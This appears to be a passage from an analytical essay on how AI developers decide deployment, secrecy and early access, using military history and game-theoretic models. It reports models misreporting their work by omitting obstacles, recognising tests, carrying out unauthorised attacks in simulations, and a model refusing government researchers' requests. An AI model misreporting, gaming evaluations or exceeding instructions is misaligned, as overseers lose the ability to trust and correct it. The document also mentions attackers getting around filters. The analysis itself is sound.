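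Customers who stayed with the older model, GPT-6 Astra, avoided the faults that had appeared in the newer one, but not the general problem of agents that exceed their instructions. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests,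 which makes good results less reassuring.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of a model's behaviour. It gives less evidence of how much the delay improved safety. The comparisons that thezvi quotes are with GPT-6, so they don't show how much OpenAI had fixed since GPT-6.1. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back partly because of inaccurate reporting, and the model it released still had a related fault.

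### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also prohibit particular uses of a model while selling it for many others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this approach with the American military. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude heavily in the war with Iran, including to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours through Maven, a military targeting platform.

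The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to two: mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that the leading models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic accepted wide deployment in copies, users and tasks, but refused one permission.

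Scharre gives some reasons for caution in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Language models can make things up, and an enemy can manipulate them by planting false data in their surroundings. Early failures can also lead an army to stop using a weapon. After the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion. Scharre still thinks the military should adopt AI faster, and he blames bureaucracy and slow purchasing for the delays so far, not ethical concerns.

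There is little public evidence about how reliable these systems are in war. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2024 evaluation in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures are two years old and measure object recognition, not decisions to attack. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed or widened.

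The Pentagon's case was also partly about reliability, but officials feared a different failure, arguing that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this fear. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials also believed, as Scharre explains, that the military needs the most capable AI without a company's restrictions to stay ahead of its rivals.

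Anthropic worried that a model would attack when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon worried that it would refuse when it shouldn't. Training a model to make one of these errors less often may lead it to make the other more often. A single failure rate can't settle such an argument, because each side could accept the other's evidence and still disagree about which failure matters more.

They also disagreed about who should decide. Kane and Chaudhry accept that leaving such policy to private companies is problematic, but think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. The Pentagon must adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, yet in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, it must also end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology.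 It therefore has a reason to choose suppliers with fewer restrictions, but lacks the means to check their products.

The Pentagon had also gone to war with almost no alternative to Claude. Kane and Chaudhry report that until 1 May 2026 it had authorised only one supplier of leading models for its most secret networks, and that it increased the number to eight after the dispute. These suppliers give it something like the warhead reserve, because their models differ from the one it has to replace. However, it has not expanded its testing to match.

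In March 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its products from defence contracts. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation under a military procurement law was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements.

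A federal appeals court in Washington then voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The procurement law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the supply-chain act covers manipulation by "any person", which the appeals court held does not require hostile intent. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

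Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests seldom succeed. But on 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. The judges in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, so neither court has decided how reliable a model must be before it can control a weapon on its own.

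## Deciding whether to keep a capability secret

Whether to keep a system secret is a separate decision from how widely to deploy it, because an organisation can use a system heavily without telling anyone or announce one that it hardly uses. Secrecy can preserve an advantage that rivals would otherwise copy or counter, but it also shuts out people who might notice that the system doesn't work.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) considers when to use secret resources such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using one can surprise an enemy but may also expose the secret, so its owner must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. In Axelrod's dice game, a player who stops at the first roll of three or more earns $8.25 on average. A player who accepts any roll earns $7, and one who holds out for a six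 loses $3, because waiting costs money.

### Waiting for higher stakes

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the idea to computer attacks. An attacker who has found a flaw in a rival's software can exploit it until the rival repairs it, but each attack may draw the rival's attention to the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev call such a means of attack a resource.

The stakes, s, are what an attack would be worth to the attacker this year. She knows this year's stakes, but only the likelihood of different stakes in future years. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if she uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if she doesn't. The discount factor, w, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. She attacks only when the stakes reach a threshold, T.

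Let V be the value of having the resource, and G(T) the average gain from attacks at stakes of T or more. An attack brings G(T) now and leaves a future worth wSV. Holding back leaves a future worth wPV. Weighting the two by their chances gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

Moving every term that contains V to the left gives

V × [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)] = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T),

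and therefore

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die that sets the stakes each year at 1 to 6. They let w be 0.9 and suppose that using the resource halves its chance of surviving, so that S = P/2. If P is 0.8 and the attacker waits for a 3 or more, she attacks in two years out of three while the resource lasts, for an average gain of 4.5. The value is

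V = (2/3 × 4.5) / (0.28 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 3/0.52 ≈ 5.77.

A threshold of 2 gives 5.75 and a threshold of 4 gives 5.43, so 3 is narrowly the best.

The first equation also contains a simpler rule. An attack reduces the expected value of the future from wPV to wSV, so it costs w(P − S)V. The attacker should go ahead whenever today's stakes are higher than that cost:

| Persistence | Stealth | Value of the resource | Future value lost by using it | Best threshold |
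|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.66 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.87 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.69 | 3.46 | 4 |

An attacker has more reason to wait when persistence is high, because acting now risks losing more, and less reason to wait when stealth is high, because an attack puts less at risk. If persistence (P) stays at 0.8 and stealth (S) rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1.

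An attacker should also wait longer when the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4 should wait for a roll of 4 instead of a roll of 3. If the stakes never change, she should attack at once and as often as she can. A pharmacy's prescriptions are worth about the same every day, so a chain with a working checker gains nothing by saving it for later.

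Axelrod and Iliev test the model on real cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm, disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It relied on four unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, but it hid its effects well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Under the model, early use is best in such a case, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

They think China acted too soon in 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics. China supplied 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again.

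The cases only weakly support the model, because Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth and persistence after the event and could have fitted the model to almost any decision. For example, they can explain why China spies on foreign companies at fairly low stakes by saying that China expected either low persistence or high stealth.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call Axelrod and Iliev's model an excellent start but incomplete. They object that nobody can measure the stakes, and that every situation seems important in a tense political climate. The model also treats each year's stakes as independent, although a crisis today makes one tomorrow more likely. It has no separate term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned of the alleged American tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev do say that an attacker should subtract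 such losses from the gains, but they leave them out of their die example.

Paulson and Griffin instead estimate the gains and losses for each possible date of an attack. If these are steady or shrink steadily, they conclude that the attacker should use the weapon now or never. For example, a weapon with a net value of 5 today is worth only 3.6 to someone who plans to use it next year, if P is 0.8 and w is 0.9. If its net value is negative, waiting doesn't make it positive. (Their formula also counts later gains from weapons that have stopped working before their first use. With constant gains and losses, correcting this leaves the rule unchanged.)

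Axelrod and Iliev reach the same conclusion for stakes that never change. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether a much better opportunity may come along. Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that rise and fall at random, but they used hindsight to pick the best date in each run, which an attacker could not do.

### A secret that may not work

Both models assume that the resource works. Suppose the attacker with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4 thinks her resource has only a 50% chance of working. If she can't repair a faulty resource and loses nothing when an attack fails, the resource's value halves but the best threshold is still 3.

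An attacker who can repair a faulty resource should attack sooner. Suppose a failed attack reveals the fault, she fixes it within the year, and the rival is as likely to notice a failed attack as a successful one. The best threshold then falls to 2. If the resource has only a one-in-five chance of working, the threshold falls to 1, because she learns whether the resource works while little is at stake.

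A realistic private test would be better still. With an even chance of a fault, the untested resource is worth 3.86, while one she knows to work is worth 5.77. A test that let her find and repair any fault before her first chance to attack would therefore be worth 1.91, more than half the average year's stakes.

The U.S. Navy went to war in 1941 without having done such a test on its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14. A magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, was supposed to set it off beneath a ship's hull, where one torpedo could break the ship in two. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the exploder under extreme secrecy. In May 1926 the station fired two torpedoes fitted with the device at an old submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two.

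One failure in two shots can't rule out a failure rate of 97 per cent, by the 95 per cent standard used earlier. But *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy counted the trial as a success and began production. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood fired torpedoes into fishing nets off Australia and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. By then, his submarines and others had fired more than 800 in combat.

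Newport had fired many practice torpedoes before the war. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official wartime history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, explains why these hadn't revealed the problem. The practice heads were lighter than the real warheads, which the Bureau kept making heavier. Newport also measured depth with an instrument placed on the torpedo where water pressure distorted its readings. The torpedo's own depth control had the same defect, so the two agreed but were both wrong. The pharmacy chain would make a similar mistake if it used one copy of its checker to grade another.

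Each fault also made the next one harder to find. While torpedoes ran too deep, nobody could tell whether the exploder worked. Once crews had corrected the depth, many torpedoes exploded too early. The exploder responded to changes in the magnetic field, which vary with latitude, so a trial off Rhode Island was a poor test of how it would work in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature in June 1943. That exposed a third fault, since the firing pins often jammed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. The exploder became reliable only in October 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor.

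Secrecy was only part of the cause. The official history says that security rules hid the defects from the people who made the rules, while some foreign powers already knew of them. But the Naval Undersea Museum also points to research budgets of about $50,000 a year and to a stock of torpedoes so small that the Navy was afraid to use them up in tests. Commanders also ignored warnings. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise failed, and many came up covered in mud from a seabed 90 feet down, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

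Some of this history is disputed. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* argues that new information will require substantially rewriting the story, which usually blames the Bureau.

Japan tested its Type 93 torpedo while keeping it secret. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes the weapon, which ran on compressed oxygen and far outranged American torpedoes. Most sailors on the ships that carried it didn't know what was in its tank, but the Japanese navy had fired it at real target ships many times before the war, and it worked. When an informant described the torpedo to the American naval attaché in Tokyo in 1940, the Bureau of Ordnance refused to believe that Japan could have built it, so the secret survived the leak.

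Britain kept its radar-jamming foil, known as Window, secret at first. Bombers dropped strips of the aluminium foil, which looked like aircraft on German radar screens. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had suggested the idea by 1937, and the British tested it in secret in early 1942. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* attributes the delay after that to the fear that Germany would copy the foil and use it against British radar. The air force first used it in a raid on Hamburg in July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers that night, a much smaller share than usual.

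The foil had very little stealth, because the enemy could pick it up off the ground. Unlike the Mark 14, it had been tested before the British put it away, so they had less reason to fear that it would fail when they needed it. Whether they waited too long is harder to judge. Germany had already thought of the same device and had held it back for the same reason, so by waiting Britain only avoided giving Germany a reason to use it. Waiting was worth more while Germany could still bomb Britain heavily than in 1943, when it had far fewer bombers to spare. In the meantime, British crews flew without the foil.

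### Revealing part of a secret

A capability can deter enemies without being used, but only if they know about it, so a government may want to reveal what it can do. But some capabilities may stop working once an enemy learns of them, and *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines these. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. The Soviets took countermeasures after a spy ring told them, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

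Green and Long recommend secrecy for a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter. By their account, based on East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications. It kept the programme secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. A government can be more open about a capability that has substitutes, especially if the enemy will be slow to respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying. The administration had other ways to intercept Soviet communications, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive.

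Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in long peacetime rivalries are similarly more likely to reveal a capability they could duplicate if they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

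Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of the later Green and Long article, identifies another drawback of secrecy that applies even in wartime. A weapon that its users never practise with under realistic conditions is likely to perform badly and may not work at all. Secrecy inside a government has a similar effect. Green and Long describe war games in which most players lack clearance for the secret weapons. The organisers tell them to assume that the weapons exist and will work, so planners rely on performance they can't question.

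### Secrecy about AI models

Letting the public use an AI model also lets rivals try to copy its capabilities. They can send it many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its accusation gives an idea of how large such copying might become.

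Wide use of a model lets rivals copy only part of what it can do. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but remained much weaker at getting facts right. Copying works best on the kinds of question that the rival has collected. But rivals and attackers can also look for requests that make the model misbehave, and whatever they find works on every identical copy.

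A developer can reveal a capability but hide part of how it works, as the Americans did with stealth aircraft. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users the answers but only a summary of the reasoning behind them, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. This also kept users from checking the full reasoning for mistakes.

Rapid progress elsewhere weakens the case for hiding a model altogether. Suppose a developer's lead is equally likely to end at any moment and lasts six months on average. The lead then has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting a year. Even if public use would destroy the lead, waiting a year in the die example would preserve a value of only about 0.9 × 0.14 × 3.5 ≈ 0.4. This is less than the lowest possible stakes of 1, so the developer should use the model at once.

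The same reasoning applies to stocks of software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which would put persistence close to 1. They expected persistence to fall as more people searched for flaws to sell. AI models that search for flaws would also lower it, and people holding secret flaws would then have a reason to use them sooner.

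A developer can also use a model privately. Staff can work with it all day without giving rivals its answers to copy, so its stealth is almost as high as its persistence. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, such a resource should be used constantly, even when the stakes are low. A developer that cares most about its lead therefore has a strong reason to use its best model heavily and in private. With an announced but restricted release, the subject of the next section, a developer gives up some of this stealth to gain customers.

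A model that staff use all day is tried out far more than the Mark 14 torpedo was during its long storage. OpenAI's staff found faults in its long-running model that tests had missed. But staff mostly write software and run experiments, so their experience reveals little about how the model would handle prescriptions. They also work for a company that wants the model to succeed, and outsiders can't check what they decide to overlook. METR examined the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack only after the attack, and on OpenAI's terms.

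Secrecy would weaken a similar check on the pharmacy chain. If every checker misread the same abbreviation, a hospital doctor might notice that the chain's patients kept arriving with the same overdose. She would be less likely to suspect the software if the chain had never said it used any.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own AI models. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or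 cause over $1 billion in damage.

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must report certain incidents within 15 days, including those in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, which keeps them from both rivals and independent researchers. The company must publish a report on each new model only when it makes the model available to others.

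These summaries depend on the company's own tests, and the law gives the office no power to repeat them. The wartime Navy had a similar arrangement. Newport sent each torpedo to the fleet with a detailed log of its test runs, and torpedo officers relied on the logs to set the depth. The logs didn't show the depth error because Newport had recorded the depth with the misplaced instrument.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over a narrower set of models. The European Commission can test a general-purpose model itself if it suspects serious risks or if the developer's documents are insufficient. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks that arise from development as well as from use. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, they should send the EU's AI Office a report before they release such a model. The report should describe how they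 have used the model, including to build or evaluate other models.

Most of these duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers can dispute the scope of that exception, since a model that writes the code for a company's next product may well be essential to it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, examines arguments on both sides. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public how many copies it runs internally, on which tasks or with what permissions.

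## Deciding who gets access first

A developer that announces a model must still decide who may use it first. The pre-release window is the period when only selected users have the model. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019 with its staged release of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam, so it withheld the largest version from the public between February and November while outside partners studied the risks.

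In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That may be because the delay had helped or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Either way, the delay could protect people for only about six months, because after that anyone could download the students' copy.

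### The restricted releases of 2026

With GPT-2, the public got the weakest version first. In 2026, developers began to give selected users the strongest version first.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected attackers to have similar tools before long and wanted defenders to repair the flaws first. The company had no plans to release the model to everyone, and said it would need better safeguards before releasing similar models.

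By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that these included power, water and healthcare companies. A week later, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class that the company had made safe for general use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5's safeguards pass some sensitive requests to an older model.

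The arrangement was still in place in mid-November. Anyone could buy Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use its twin, which lacks those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public waited nine weeks for most of Mythos's capabilities and, after seven months, still did not have the rest.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 in June because the US government asked it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a preview for a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI expected the preview to last a few weeks, and it has since released the model to the public. The model came with stronger protections against sensitive requests about hacking.

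GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI had classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations and, according to its announcement, planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. OpenAI already handled such requests by giving only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described in June.

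Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Google wanted to keep the model from hackers while it used these members' experience to improve the safeguards. About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Fairwind members still get a version with special cyber capabilities, and Google plans to add hundreds more members, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

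In all four cases, the developer kept a second restriction after the window closed. The public has the model, but filters block part of what it can do. Anthropic's results on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public register of known software flaws, show how much now depends on those filters. The restricted Mythos 5.1 scores 78.3 per cent, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public, scores 81.3 per cent with its safeguards switched off. An attacker who got around the public model's filters would have little reason to steal the restricted one.

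### A race between patches and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate how long a window should last. In its model, a developer first chooses a window of zero weeks (public release) to 48 weeks, or an embargo, which keeps the new AI model from everyone. One defender and one attacker then race over a small number of software flaws for 48 weekly rounds, and each can take one step per round.

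The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it on every machine, a figure Landolt and colleagues base on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the software. The attacker can use a working exploit every week, but gains less from it as the patch spreads.

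The chance that a step succeeds in a given week depends on which AI model the player has. If that chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the steps add up. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always takes one week. If both sides have the model, the average times for a single flaw are

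attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks.

The same sums with their figures for older models give:

| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o (2024) | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

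Better models make both attackers and defenders faster, but attackers gain more if both always get access at the same time. The defender finishes four weeks ahead of the attacker with GPT-4o, but three weeks behind with Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues find that the attack frequency in their model rises from 0.27 in the first case to 0.34 in the second, while the defender's overall result hardly changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. On this scale, 1 is roughly the damage from one flaw that an attacker exploits on every machine for a week.

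In the last row of the table, the defender is exactly as fast as in the row above, but the window lets it ship the patch before the attacker is ready. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that how well the defender does depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how capable their shared model is. An embargo doesn't create a gap either, because it leaves both sides with the old model.

To find the best window, they work backwards from the last week of the race to see how both players would respond to each possible length, then subtract a penalty for every week of delay. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's result by 3.48, while the delay subtracts 1.2 at their chosen penalty of 0.05 a week. A gap that never closed would improve the result by about 3.75, so holding the model back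 for the other 24 weeks would add only about 0.27 and subtract another 1.2.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances by giving test results and other documents to five copies of GPT-5.1, telling each to play a different security expert, such as a malware specialist or a compliance officer, and averaging their answers. To allow for error, they drew 150 random sets of chances for each new model, based on how much the five copies had disagreed. A window was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws. But the five copies are likely to share the same mistakes, as copies of the pharmacy checker would, so their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

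How harmful a public release looks depends heavily on the weekly chance of writing an exploit, which the panel put at 0.14 for Opus 4.6 and 0.26 for Mythos Preview. If that chance had stayed at 0.14 and the others had risen as estimated, the attacker and the defender would each need about ten weeks with Mythos Preview, and a public release would look much less harmful. A later model that is unusually good at writing and testing patches might even favour the defender when everyone has it.

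Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay rather than measuring it. They tried a range of costs, looked for those at which the best window was neither zero nor the whole period, and picked one of them, so the best window was bound to fall somewhere in between. They are open about this and present the result as support for the strategy, not for a precise duration. The best window also lengthens from 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 with two. Their method can handle at most three flaws, whereas Anthropic's partners had found 10,000.

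Some evidence supports giving defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, before the public had access to a model of this kind. This shows that a defender can do a lot with a head start, but not how many of those flaws an attacker would otherwise have found.

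In the model, attackers also stay one generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. In reality, they can wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months that December.

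With a lag of three months, attackers would catch up about 11 weeks before the 24-week window ends. The average patch would have shipped in week 10, so only a third of machines would have it when attackers caught up three weeks later. With a lag of four months, about three-quarters would have it, and with eight months, every machine would have it long before attackers caught up. Whether the window is long enough therefore depends largely on the lag in hacking skills, which nobody knows. Both estimates concern general ability and predate Mythos Preview. The lag may be longer for a restricted model because rivals can't train on its answers, although they can query the filtered version once it is public.

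If attackers are likely to have an equally good model in three months, a developer gains more by speeding up repairs than by restricting access for longer. Once attackers have that model, holding back its own mainly deprives the defenders who are still waiting for it.

### Objections to selective access

Early access is very valuable even to a company with no interest in security. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and, according to Anthropic, had the highest scores of any model on various coding tests. Its first users included some of the world's richest companies. Developers are not elected, yet they can favour their customers and allies when they hand out such advantages.

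Anthropic defends this choice on the grounds that these companies make software almost everyone uses. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, hundreds of millions of people who never had access to the model benefit. This is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker reason to include a bank, which mainly protects itself and its customers. Developers can also limit how early users exploit their advantage. Anthropic gave its partners the model for defensive security work, and Google forbids Fairwind members to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Outsiders can do little to check that the partners keep to such terms.

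Smaller defenders have a different complaint. A regional hospital with its own software gets no help from Apple's patches, and it can't use the best model to look for flaws while the window lasts. Attackers don't have the model either, so the hospital is no worse off than under an embargo, except when others ship patches that it is slow to install, because attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues say the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

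Anthropic responded to this problem in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers on Anthropic's business plan can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but can't give the model other instructions. Security companies are building it into their products in the same way. These limits make it hard for a user to ask for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These measures help most where the difficulty is finding flaws, and less at a hospital whose two technicians already have more patches than they can install.

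Leaks would undo the window altogether. A headline on the technology site VKTR refers to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. A headline can't establish what the group did with it, but the figures from the race show what would be at stake. If attackers get the model at the start, the defender is no better off than under a public release, and the developer has still paid 1.2 for the delay. With a chance q of such a leak, the window is worth

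(1 − q) × 3.48 − 1.2

more than a public release. That is positive as long as q is below about 66 per cent, so a window can be worthwhile even if a leak is quite likely.

But the risk of a leak grows with every organisation that joins. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model at the start, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent with 50 members and 87 per cent with 200. The window would stop being worthwhile at just over 100 members. This calculation leaves out the extra people each new member brings to repair flaws, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a careless member. Still, admitting more organisations makes selective access fairer but less secure. Giving smaller organisations only the patches is attractive partly because it avoids this conflict.

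If a company shouldn't choose the first users alone, a government might do it. The US government knows which power stations matter most and has intelligence about foreign hackers, and voters can hold it to account. It began to take on this role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

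OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling its models sooner, but its point about defenders abroad is still a good one, since a flaw in a widely used program affects users in every country.

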